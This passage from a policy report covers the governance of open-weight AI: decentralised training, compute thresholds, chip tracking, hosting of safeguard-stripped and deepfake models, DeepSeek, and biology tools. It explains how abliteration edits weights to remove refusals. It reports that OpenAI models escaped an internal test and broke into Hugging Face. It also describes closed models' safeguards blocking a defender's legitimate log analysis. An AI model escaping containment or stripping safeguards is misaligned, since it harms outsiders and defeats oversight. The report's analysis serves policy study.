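It also leaves out the efficiency lost by training across distant sites. In experiments with DiLoCo, going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing. If each further eightfold increase caused the same proportional loss, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as one in a data centre. A frontier run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 chips for three months. The same run would need 4,000 contributors with eight chips each, and the lost efficiency would extend it to about fifteen months. Covenant-72B had about 20 contributors, and recruiting 4,000 would also be hard to do quietly.

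### What governments would find harder

Kryś and colleagues expect decentralised training to weaken oversight in three ways. More groups could train capable models, which would matter most if the companies that now publish their weights stopped doing so. Governments would find it harder to shut a model down, because a network with no central server has no obvious owner who could be ordered to do it. And a developer could divide a large run among several cloud companies so that none of them saw enough to report, which is called compute structuring.

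Compute structuring has drawn the most technical work, and researchers disagree about how serious it is. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes that rules on computing must be designed to detect and prevent illicit distributed training, and recommends countermeasures. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) developed a detection method based on what cloud companies can realistically observe, and found that it worked efficiently against the adversaries they considered. They warn that future changes in how people use AI chips could invalidate the method. Kryś and colleagues think detection will be difficult unless cloud companies share information, which few of them have a commercial reason to do.

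Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, told Transformer that people exaggerate the danger. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier run, even one spread over many sites, and a government can track these companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. This argument is strong for frontier models but weaker for a run like Marin's, which needed only about 800 chips.

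Reinforcement learning, the kind of practice on graded tasks that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, may be easier to spread out than pretraining. Each machine can generate attempts at the tasks separately, using a slightly outdated copy of the model, so the machines need to exchange updates less often. The INTELLECT-2 project used more than 800 machines in this way. Kryś and colleagues note that its model seemed to perform worse than the one it started from, though the cause may have been unrelated to the decentralised method. If other groups could train a downloaded model on scattered machines, they might make it better at hacking without doing a large pretraining run.

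Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralisation, which could reduce the power of a few large companies and let hospitals or other organisations contribute to a model without handing over their private data. Governments may want it too. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, consider distributed training as a way for Europe to build frontier models despite having too little power at any single site and too few chips in any one country. A rule against training across distances would therefore hurt some of the governments that might be asked to enforce it.

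### Chip supply, smuggling and new hardware

The strongest reason to expect that governments can keep finding large training runs is that a small number of factories produce almost all advanced AI chips. These factories depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. Barnett thinks tracking new chips as they leave the factories is considerably easier than finding chips already sold.

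American export controls use the same bottleneck. Since 2022 they have restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment needed to make them. Ansari points out that the rules do not by themselves verify where a chip goes after its first sale, or stop a buyer from renting similar chips through a cloud service. Smuggled chips are especially hard to track later, because they may not appear in the financial and shipping records that investigators normally use.

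An inspectorate could account for 99.8% of the world's AI chips and still miss enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, although somebody would have to gather the missing chips and power them. Such a run would take 32,000 chips, about one in 500 of the world's stock, which Epoch estimated as equivalent to 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If the requirement fell to a tenth of that, which might be only a year or two away, one chip in 5,000 would be enough.

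China has a strong reason to make its own chips, since the controls are aimed at it. Independent Chinese factories would not by themselves scatter chips around the world, because large factories are easy to find. But tracking their chips would require China's cooperation, which is one reason MIRI's treaty has the United States and China verify each other.

A new way of making chips without enormous factories would be more disruptive, but Barnett considers it speculative and unlikely in the near term. Chip-making is among the most complex industrial processes, and new methods have taken decades to mature. This seems the least urgent of the changes that could undermine the fourth assumption.

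Governments could also have a meter built into each chip, which might count the chip's operations and report large training runs wherever it was. According to research that Ansari reviews, no functional prototype exists, development would take 18 months to 4 years, and it would take another 4 years before enough of the new chips were in use. Over the shortest of these timelines, five and a half years, the computing needed for today's capabilities would fall about 400-fold if it fell by a factor of 3 each year.

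### Running models at home

Most people will never train a large model, but many can run one. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models running on a home graphics card catch up with frontier models within a year. This was still its latest estimate in November 2026. Larger models are also moving out of the data centre. NVIDIA (2026) explains how to run what it calls frontier-class models on eight of its small desktop machines linked together. NVIDIA sells these machines, so its description is partly an advertisement.

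Neither example involves training a frontier model at home, but even a government that can find every large training site can't find every set of eight small computers on a desk.

The price of using models is falling even faster than the computing needed to train them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites evidence that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark. Better algorithms explain only part of this. For open-weight models on one difficult science test, they cut the price by a factor of about 3.2 a year, once researchers allow for cheaper hardware. Prices also fall because developers spend more on training to make models cheaper to run.

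### More computing while a model runs

A model can often give a better answer if it spends longer on the question, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. This is called inference scaling, because inference is the technical term for running a model. It is a separate problem for compute thresholds, because a developer can gain capability without doing any more training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the main compute thresholds don't account for inference scaling. As an illustration, he suggests that a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that thinks for longer.

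Using less computing for training means that every difficult answer takes more. Researchers have estimated that training a model with 10 to 100 times more computing can cut the computing needed to run it by a factor of about 10, at the same level of performance. If the same trade-off holds in reverse, cutting training by a factor of 100 would mean that each answer takes 10 to 100 times more computing. A company with millions of customers could hardly afford that, but somebody who needs only one working attack might gladly pay for it, so inference scaling may be worth more to such an attacker than to an ordinary business.

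Extra thinking has limits. Repeated attempts help most when the user can tell which one succeeded, as with software that either runs or crashes. They help much less in biology, where checking an answer can take weeks in a laboratory. Barnett adds that if dangerous results took a very large amount of computing, people could get them only on big clusters, which governments might already be watching. But that protection is shrinking. Epoch AI reported on its *Publications* page in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing had grown 2.6 times.

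Regulators could monitor how people use models as well as how developers train them. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor use and finds that cloud companies already have the basic technology for 15 of them. These methods all work when the company running the model cooperates and the user has modest skills, but none was adequate against a capable state. Fine-tuning also removes any controls inside the model. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, although a second rater agreed on five of the seven methods both assessed. Monitoring individual requests is far more intrusive than monitoring training runs, and it isn't possible when someone runs a model on their own machine.

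### One threshold with two purposes

The leading companies' own computing keeps growing, which both supports and complicates the fourth assumption. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to stay ahead because they can adopt any useful method that decentralised projects invent. In 2030, the world's most capable model will probably still come from a very large site.

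Ansari's paper on hardware cites a proposal to raise the European compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically, since that growth will otherwise put many more models above it. A higher threshold makes sense for identifying the few most advanced developers. But a threshold meant to restrict a fixed capability has to fall along with the cost of reaching that capability, which Toner expects to keep falling.

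A single compute threshold soon becomes unable to both follow the frontier and catch copies of older frontier models. Suppose a frontier model takes 10^26 FLOP to train, frontier training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year, and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. After three years, the frontier is at about 10^28 FLOP, but somebody could reproduce the original model with less than 4 × 10^24. A threshold that followed the frontier would be more than 3,000 times too high to catch the copy. One low enough to catch it would also cover projects like Marin, along with a growing number of universities and small companies whose models are harmless.

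## Records of how open-weight models are used and misused

A limit on training does not affect models people have already downloaded. Outsiders learn how people use those models mainly from the platforms that host them, from journalists and auditors who search the platforms, and from a few victims who publish what happened to them. These records establish that people strip the safeguards from capable models within days and that many people want to use image models for sexual abuse, but they provide much weaker evidence about fraud and hacking.

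### How many people use them

The best-known place to download a model is Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish one. Huang (2026) reports in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that it has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, and that more than 200,000 companies use it to find, adapt or run AI. These totals don't measure how much each model is used. Many of the models may have hardly any users, while a company that downloads a model once might run it for thousands of employees.

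NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, but the sale has not closed. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that this was still the plan on 4 December, when regulators had yet to approve the sale.

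Hugging Face's owner matters because, as MacCarthy pointed out, the platform is one of the few places where a government could restrict open-weight models after release. NVIDIA sells the chips that run these models and has published more than 500 models on the platform, so it benefits when more people use them. Huang promises that the platform will stay open to every model builder and won't require NVIDIA's hardware. He also lists safety and model evaluation among the things NVIDIA can improve, but he makes no commitment about models with their safeguards removed.

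### Models without refusals

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports over 6,000 abliterated models alone, up from about 600 in 2024.

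The total is about 0.2% of all models on the platform, but the percentage matters little because one good stripped model would be enough for most purposes. Uploaders choose their own tags, so the count misses any stripped model that isn't tagged as one. It probably also includes many versions of the same few original models.

Abliteration became popular because it is much easier than retraining. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that one small part of a model's internal activity largely determined whether it refused a request. Somebody can find that part by comparing the model's activity on harmful and harmless requests, and then edit the weights so that this activity no longer has any effect. The rest of the model stays almost the same, so it remains about as capable as before. Removing safeguards used to take time and expertise, but free software now automates most of the process.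 Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one such program, told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing else.

Weidmann is right that many users of a model stripped of its safeguards mean no harm. A security tester may be tired of refusals, and a novelist may want a convincing villain. The models are also useful to criminals, and Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, calls the platform "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. Ready-made copies matter more for people who couldn't do that or wouldn't bother.

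### What Hugging Face forbids

*Hugging Face Content Policy*, archived by ConductAtlas, requires uploaders to take steps beforehand to minimise the risk that a model could produce child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The company can remove content and suspend accounts. According to another ConductAtlas extract, the policy also bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code.

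The word "designed" makes it unclear whether most stripped models are covered. A model that will answer any question can write malicious code, but its uploader may not have designed it for that. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had other stripped models on the site, including another GLM-5.3, and that other people were offering models explicitly for attacks. One model's makers claimed they had tested it by using it to produce working ransomware. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

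If the platform acts only on a model's name or description, uploaders can comply by choosing a blander name. Testing what each model does would be a better basis for enforcement, but it would be expensive with 3 million models. The platform does scan uploads automatically. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, explains that a partner company checks models for malicious code that could damage the user's own device. A model that writes effective ransomware for its user can pass that check.

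### Sexual deepfakes

The strongest evidence of misuse concerns sexual images of real people. In July 2026 the nonprofit AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit of Spaces, which are small applications on Hugging Face that let people use a model in a web browser without downloading it. The researchers tried the image-editing models that the site ranked highest, reviewed the safeguards on a larger number of Spaces, and set up their own Spaces to see what visitors would ask for.

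| What the researchers did | What they found |
| --- | --- |
| Asked nine highly ranked models to undress a person in an AI-generated picture | Seven did so at the first plain request |
| Reviewed nearly 500 Spaces | 3% showed evidence of checks on the output, and none checked the request |
| Collected 1,081 submissions to their own tool within a week | 73% were sexual, or about 790 |
| Sorted the sexual submissions | 83% sought to undress or sexualise someone, and 6.7%, or about 53, involved a minor |

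Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* is the source for the number of submissions, and it also reports that the researchers' tool never generated any images. The researchers had not labelled the tool as suitable for adult content, so visitors were not responding to an advertisement for such content. Of the requests to undress or sexualise someone, 95% targeted women.

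The researchers in this audit ran the models themselves, so they knew which models were involved. Their tests on artificial pictures show what the models can do, and the requests to a tool that makes no images show what people wanted, but neither shows how many real people have suffered. That number is unlikely to be small, given that seven working tools were near the top of the rankings and so many requests were made in a week.

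Journalists have found models on Hugging Face made for producing sexual images of real people without their consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* used two researchers' data to trace models from another site, Civitai, to copies on Hugging Face. An archive of the Civitai models linked to the copies, so people could still find them. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models explicitly named for making pornographic images of female celebrities. These file names make the models' purpose much clearer than that of a language model stripped of its safeguards, and Hugging Face's policy plainly forbids sexual content made without consent.

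The Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter in which Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain its enforcement. The company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers of image tools, but said it wasn't technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. A week after the letter, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. The prototype offers a practical alternative to platform-wide filtering, but it doesn't disprove the company's claim, because testing an application once is much easier than checking everything people do with it.

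A host has more control over a Space, which people use through the host's website, than over a model they download. Hugging Face could remove a Space and end everyone's access to it, much as a closed developer can withdraw a model. But anyone who had downloaded the underlying model could keep using it. The *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that combats child abuse imagery, calls for independent audits before and after a model's launch. With open-weight models, only the audit before launch can prevent a dangerous download.

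### Fraud and malware

The records are weaker for fraud and malware. ITPro's *The risks of open source AI models* mentions GhostGPT, a malicious tool that could help with business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a colleague or supplier to obtain money. The article reports that GhostGPT is believed to be based on open-source AI, but gives no test or confession to support this. A criminal tool could instead pass its users' requests to a jailbroken closed model.

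*Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, a January 2026 Reuters report by Vicens, has more evidence about the models than about crime. Researchers found thousands of servers running open-source language models outside the security controls of the large platforms, and hundreds of instances where someone had removed the guardrails. Criminals could take over such machines and use them for spam, phishing or disinformation. The researchers could see these servers because they were reachable from the internet, so they would not have seen models that criminals run on private computers.

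In August 2026 the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to a brief Axios report. An agent consists of a model and the software that lets it take actions, and either can be open-source without the other. The attackers therefore may not have used an open-weight model.

### What closed developers report

Frontier developers have reported serious misuse of their own models, often in more detail. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic could reconstruct what happened because the attackers' requests had gone through its service, and it could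 close their accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) refers to a September 2026 case in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work.

Closed models have also produced sexual images in very large numbers. When users of X discovered that xAI's Grok would undress people in photographs, requests reached 6,700 an hour by some researchers' estimates, according to Lawfare. That number is far higher than anything AI Forensics recorded on Hugging Face, probably because Grok was built into a popular social network. Users needed no special skill and didn't have to download anything, and they could post the result directly in a reply to the person they wanted to harass.

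These cases are a good reason not to treat closed models as safe, but they can't establish that people misuse closed models more often. Suppose criminals misused open and closed models 200 times each. If closed developers discovered and reported half of their cases, while investigators identified the model in only 2% of the open-weight cases, the public record would contain 100 closed cases and four open ones. Nobody knows the real detection rates, and developers choose which of their own cases to publish.

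### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping an internal test, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #78*. The models reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with the public models. Such tampering could have spread the damage to many users.

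In this case, OpenAI ran a test that harmed a company with no say in how the test was done. Plans that rely on frontier developers usually treat testing as a protection for everyone else, but moving all dangerous work to a few careful companies would not remove the danger to outsiders.

The investigators wanted AI to help analyse a record of more than 17,000 events. They first tried closed frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Fortune (2026) describes the breach as apparently among the first real examples of this kind of autonomous attack, and notes that the choice of a Chinese model for the defence attracted even more attention.

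Hugging Face has an interest in a story that makes open-weight models look useful, but it names the model and explains why the alternatives failed. It also says the case is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A closed developer could solve part of the problem by giving verified defenders access with fewer filters, but a company that can't send its credentials to anyone else would still need a model it could run itself.

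GLM-5.2 was useful here partly because it didn't refuse to work with attack code. CAISI found the same when it gave the model attack-building tasks. A model can't easily distinguish someone examining an exploit to repair a system from someone examining it to break in, so safeguards strict enough to stop attackers will sometimes stop victims too.

### The case for openness

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has argued for openness since long before the breach. In 2023 he told a US House committee that open AI lets small companies compete and helps universities, nonprofits and governments check what large companies do. Huang makes a similar economic argument, that businesses and public institutions can build on advanced models without training every one from scratch.

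SaferAI, a nonprofit run by Henry Papadatos, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks in its tests. That result is strong evidence against Delangue's safety argument, because people who download a model to misuse it get the same capabilities as people who download it to inspect it. The result doesn't address his point about competition. People could accept both the result and that point and still disagree about whether to publish a particular model.

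Most of the industry has supported open-weight models, at least in public. In July 2026, NVIDIA organised an open letter against restricting them. Masnick (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after their absence had drawn news coverage, and that Anthropic did not sign. All of these companies have a financial interest in whether open-weight models are restricted.

The benefit to independent safety research is easier to demonstrate. With the weights, university researchers can study a model's internals, retrain it and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. Outsiders can do little of this with a closed model, which its developer may change or retire. Hossain and colleagues needed weights to discover how easily a model's refusals can be removed. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that existing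 methods can meaningfully reduce the risks, and that making open-weight models safer may be the most important use of research on safeguards.

Abliteration came out of this kind of research. Arditi's group was studying how models refuse, which is useful for making refusals sturdier, and others turned the finding into a tool for stripping refusals from models. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about such models.

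### What happened after Z.AI waited

Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, which is the clearest case so far of restraint by an open-weight developer outside the group that most safety plans cover. The company was not on METR's list or in the White House review. OpenAI also postponed its gpt-oss models in 2025 for more safety tests, but it already had a policy and a large safety staff.

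Z.AI presented the release as help for defenders. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Axios reports that the company acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

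Z.AI published the weights on Friday 28 August. By the following Monday, a startup called Abliteration was offering a version without the built-in refusals, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The startup advertised it for offensive hacking and security testing, and said the model could still reason, write code and act as an agent. The version kept some limits, such as a ban on text about child sexual abuse. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, was alarmed that American companies could sell dangerous capabilities without oversight. No federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into a model.

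The delay therefore lasted 14 days. Any improvement it made to the model's refusals lasted about three days. The delay still had some value, because any flaw repaired in that time stays repaired even if an attacker's copy of the model has no safeguards.

The delay is also relevant to Amodei's hope that careful practices will spread from leading companies to their rivals. Z.AI gave security partners early access, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview four months before. Z.AI may have copied Anthropic, or it may only have wanted to avoid blame for an attack. In either case, it is mildly encouraging that Z.AI chose to wait when it could have published immediately.

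### What the records miss

When people run a model on their own computers, nobody else sees what they do with it, and even a well-informed victim of an attack may not be able to identify the model afterwards. Hugging Face had a complete list of the attacker's recorded actions, but in mid-July it still didn't know whether they came from a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one. OpenAI later provided the answer, which might never have been found if the attacker had been a stranger using a downloaded model.

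Databases of AI incidents can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) is an entry that an AI system wrote from news articles. It classifies the AI Forensics findings as an incident on the grounds that seven of the nine tools directly caused harm by making sexual images without consent, including images of minors. But those tests used a picture of a person who didn't exist, and the figure for minors came from requests that the researchers' tool never fulfilled. Real victims very probably exist, but the entry misstates the evidence for them. A comparison of open and closed models based on counts of such entries would partly measure news coverage.

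The absence of a known catastrophe is also weak evidence of safety. If models like GLM-5.3 caused one catastrophe a year on average, there would still be a 76% chance of seeing none in the 99 days between the publication of its weights and 5 December 2026. If they caused one every ten years, the chance would be 97%. Sexual deepfakes are so common that we can learn a lot about them from a week of observation, but a few months of records aren't enough to tell whether the risk of a rare disaster is small or intolerable.

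## Case reports from other sectors

Most known misuse involves models from companies that governments were already watching, but capable models can also come from unexpected places. DeepSeek, whose R1 model alarmed American technology companies in January 2025, grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. Hundreds of university groups build AI tools for biology that no frontier developer tests or controls.

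Like the famous business failures, these cases can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens, because nobody writes about the hedge funds that bought chips and built nothing.

### A hedge fund with 10,000 chips

Liang Wenfeng founded High-Flyer in 2015 to trade shares using AI. It became the first Chinese fund of its kind to raise more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion), according to WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), Liang says the fund had 100 AI chips in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. In 2021 it built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s for 1 billion yuan (roughly $150 million). Liang says trading alone would have needed only a few chips, and he attributes the rest to curiosity about what AI could do.

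The fund saved money by building its own servers. An, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, report that each server delivered 83% of the performance of Nvidia's standard model at 60% of the price. With savings on the network, the whole cluster cost about half the usual amount. Its roughly 1,250 servers drew 2.5 kilowatts each, or about 3 megawatts in total, compared with the 100 megawatts or more that the largest training runs now draw.

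High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would build large AI models, and the next month it named the new company DeepSeek. Venture capitalists were wary because they wanted products quickly and Liang wanted to do research. DeepSeek therefore relied on High-Flyer's money and computers, and at first borrowed some of its staff. Liang gave most of the core technical jobs to recent graduates.

### What DeepSeek's models cost

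DeepSeek spent $294,000 on the training that turned its V3 model into R1, on top of about $6 million for V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates the cost of V3 from technical details DeepSeek published. A cluster of 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, needed 3.7 days for each trillion tokens, and V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion. The run therefore took about 55 days and 2.7 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.3 million at $2 per chip-hour. Epoch thinks this is, if anything, high for a model of that design.

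SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimates, from a count of the equipment, that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to run. High-Flyer also uses these servers for trading, so the total is not the cost of any one model.

| What the figure covers | Cost | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Further training to turn V3 into R1 | $294,000 | Scientific American |
| One training run for V3, at rental prices | $5.3 million | Epoch AI |
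| High-Flyer's 2021 cluster | About $150 million | 于 |
| Operating the servers | $944 million | SemiAnalysis |
| Buying the servers | $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis |

These figures measure different costs. Liang explained in 2023 that copying a model from public papers and code takes only a few training runs, or just fine-tuning, while research takes many experiments. A group that has the V3 weights and a working method might therefore add reasoning skills for a few hundred thousand dollars, but inventing the next method requires a budget closer to SemiAnalysis's figures.

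Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the European compute threshold and about a thirtieth of California's. The further training for R1 added too little to reach either threshold, so neither would have covered a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1. A law based on a company's spending might have covered DeepSeek, but only if it counted equipment shared with DeepSeek's parent hedge fund and the government enforcing the law had authority over a company in Hangzhou.

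### Suspicion, then investment

President Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries", according to NTD's *The Man Behind the Chinese Hedge Fund That Spooked Silicon Valley*. He was talking about competition, and said American companies needed to concentrate on winning.

Others doubted that DeepSeek's account was complete. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek was hiding 50,000 H100s because American export controls banned their sale to China. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, noted that Wang gave no evidence. SemiAnalysis put the number of H100s at about 10,000. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that the R1 run used 512 H800s, and that Nvidia confirmed it had delivered them before restrictions took effect. This does not establish how many chips the company owned in total.

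Chinese investors responded by funding DeepSeek. In June 2026 the company took outside investment for the first time, in a round of about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Its founder, Liang, supplied about 20 billion yuan of that (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes a round of nearly $16 billion that October, with state-backed institutions among the investors. DeepSeek is now well funded and well known to governments. It reports that its newest model matches the best closed models on many reasoning tests (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), though the UK's AISI found the model at least five months behind in hacking.

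### Meituan and Xiaomi

Other Chinese companies have come to AI from businesses even less related to it. In 2025, the food delivery company Meituan published LongCat-Flash, a model with 560 billion parameters, and the phone maker Xiaomi published the much smaller MiMo-7B.

It is hard to say how close Meituan and Xiaomi have come to the frontier. Epoch AI's list of findings on open-weight models has no separate estimate for either company. Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek made the open-weight models that did best in the British and American government tests, so Meituan and Xiaomi were probably further behind than the 3 to 10 months measured for the leading open-weight models.

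A company that also has a business outside AI may be easier to influence than a specialised AI laboratory, because it has customers, licences and a reputation to lose. Amazon and the South Korean search company Naver both started in other businesses, and both are on METR's list of companies with a safety policy. DeepSeek was less exposed to this pressure while its founder's fund financed it.

### Who could have seen DeepSeek coming

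Public sources drew attention to DeepSeek well before it became famous. In 2023 the Chinese magazine Caijing Eleven counted no more than five companies in China with over 10,000 AI chips, and High-Flyer was one of them, as 于 reported that May. In the 20 months between that report and the release of R1, An and colleagues published the design of the cluster, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch".

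Anyone following chips and papers could therefore have put DeepSeek on a short list, but they could not have known how good R1 would be or when it would arrive. In 2021 they would have had even less evidence, because a hedge fund has an obvious reason to buy computers. Liang says most people didn't understand the investment at the time.

The same method would work less well today. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so High-Flyer's cluster was equivalent to roughly 3,000 H100s, or about 1/5,000 of the world's stock at the end of 2025. A list of everyone who owns that much computing could now include thousands of owners, most of them harmless.

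One assumption behind present oversight is that dangerous capabilities appear first at a few known developers. DeepSeek's history does little to weaken this assumption, because R1 followed o1 by about four months and did not overtake it. It casts more doubt on the belief that important training needs large, visible sites. It also shows that a warning achieves little by itself, since American officials restricted chip exports to China in 2022 and DeepSeek still trained R1 on chips it had bought legally.

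### AI tools for biology

Biological design tools learn from protein or genome sequences much as language models learn from text. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, and their order largely determines its shape and function. Some tools predict the shape or function of a given sequence, while others propose new sequences for a purpose the user specifies, such as making a protein that attaches to a particular target in the body. Someone still has to make and test the result in a laboratory.

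Zakaria (2026) notes in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that AI-enabled biological tools could speed up drug and vaccine work that once took years of experiments. The same abilities could help someone develop a new pathogen or get around existing countermeasures. These specialised tools are more likely to extend what an expert can do, whereas a chatbot is most worrying when it helps a novice do what experts already can.

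Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, funded by Sentinel Bio, is the broadest survey of who builds these models. It covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including general language models used in biology. Universities produced the vast majority, though companies made more of the best-known ones. About one in five is a fine-tuned version of another model, most often the protein model ESM-2.

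Most of these models are small, typically with tens of millions to a few billion parameters. Their reported training compute ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, and the largest biology-specific training runs still use only about a hundredth of the compute of frontier runs. Epoch thinks progress depends more on good data than on compute, and that this may be especially true for abilities relevant to misuse.

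### How few tools have safeguards

Only 3.2% of the models in Epoch's survey have a documented safeguard, and 2.5% have a documented risk assessment. General language models account for much of this, since 95% of the frontier language models have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. Epoch's percentages imply that about 17 biology-specific models have any safeguard, and that only about six of those had dangerous sequences filtered out of their training data.

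Those numbers may be slightly too low. Epoch used language models to extract details from the papers, and staff then checked every safeguard the software found. They checked by hand for missed safeguards only in the 72 most notable models. The survey also provides little information about tools that drug companies keep private.

Many of the biological models surveyed may not need safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry group, sets aside many tools that only classify or check data and focuses on those that contribute materially to design. A survey that counts every model equally can't show how many dangerous ones lack safeguards.

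RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British research institute, built their Global Risk Index to identify worrying AI biological tools. One concern behind it is that someone could misuse tools that predict how viruses mutate (RAND, *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*). The index rates each tool on how useful its abilities would be for misuse, how mature it is and how easily people can get it (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*). These ratings are a better guide to risk than a count of safeguards, because a powerful tool that nobody can obtain is less urgent than a moderately powerful one that anyone can download.

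RAND and CLTR don't name the tools they finally assessed, and Epoch leaves its data on safeguards out of the public version of its database. They have good reason to withhold this information, because a public list of the most dangerous and least protected tools would help people who want to misuse them. But outsiders can't easily check the ratings, and a university may not learn that its tool is on the list unless somebody tells it.

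Direct tests of what the tools can do would help more than either survey. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues that researchers now run several kinds of biology tests on general AI models, but still lack basic measurements for specialised biology models.

General models also make specialised biological models easier to use. The Frontier Model Forum warns that combining an AI agent with biological tools may create greater risks than either does alone. An agent can plan the work and operate software that people used to need training to use. If the agent is an open-weight model, no frontier developer is involved.

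### What Evo 2 left out

Evo 2, a genome model with 40 billion parameters from the nonprofit Arc Institute, is one of the few specialised tools whose makers assessed its risks before release. Arc trained it on the genomes of a wide range of living things but excluded viruses that infect people and other complex organisms. The exclusion was meant to make the model poor at understanding or designing such viruses, so that Arc could publish the weights.

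As with filtered language models, the missing data may still exist elsewhere. Epoch warns that once the weights are public, fine-tuning on suitable data can restore the ability.

Researchers who later tested Evo 2 in this way found that the exclusion was only partly effective. Further training restored some of the missing predictive ability, with modest accuracy. The protection is weaker than Arc would have wanted but still useful, since restoring the ability requires data, equipment and enough expertise to judge the results, and anyone with all three was already more dangerous than most people.

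Evo 2 shows that a small developer can take precautions without the budget of a frontier company, though most developers in Epoch's survey reported taking none. Because it is only one model, and its makers were careful, it can't show how well filtering would work in general.

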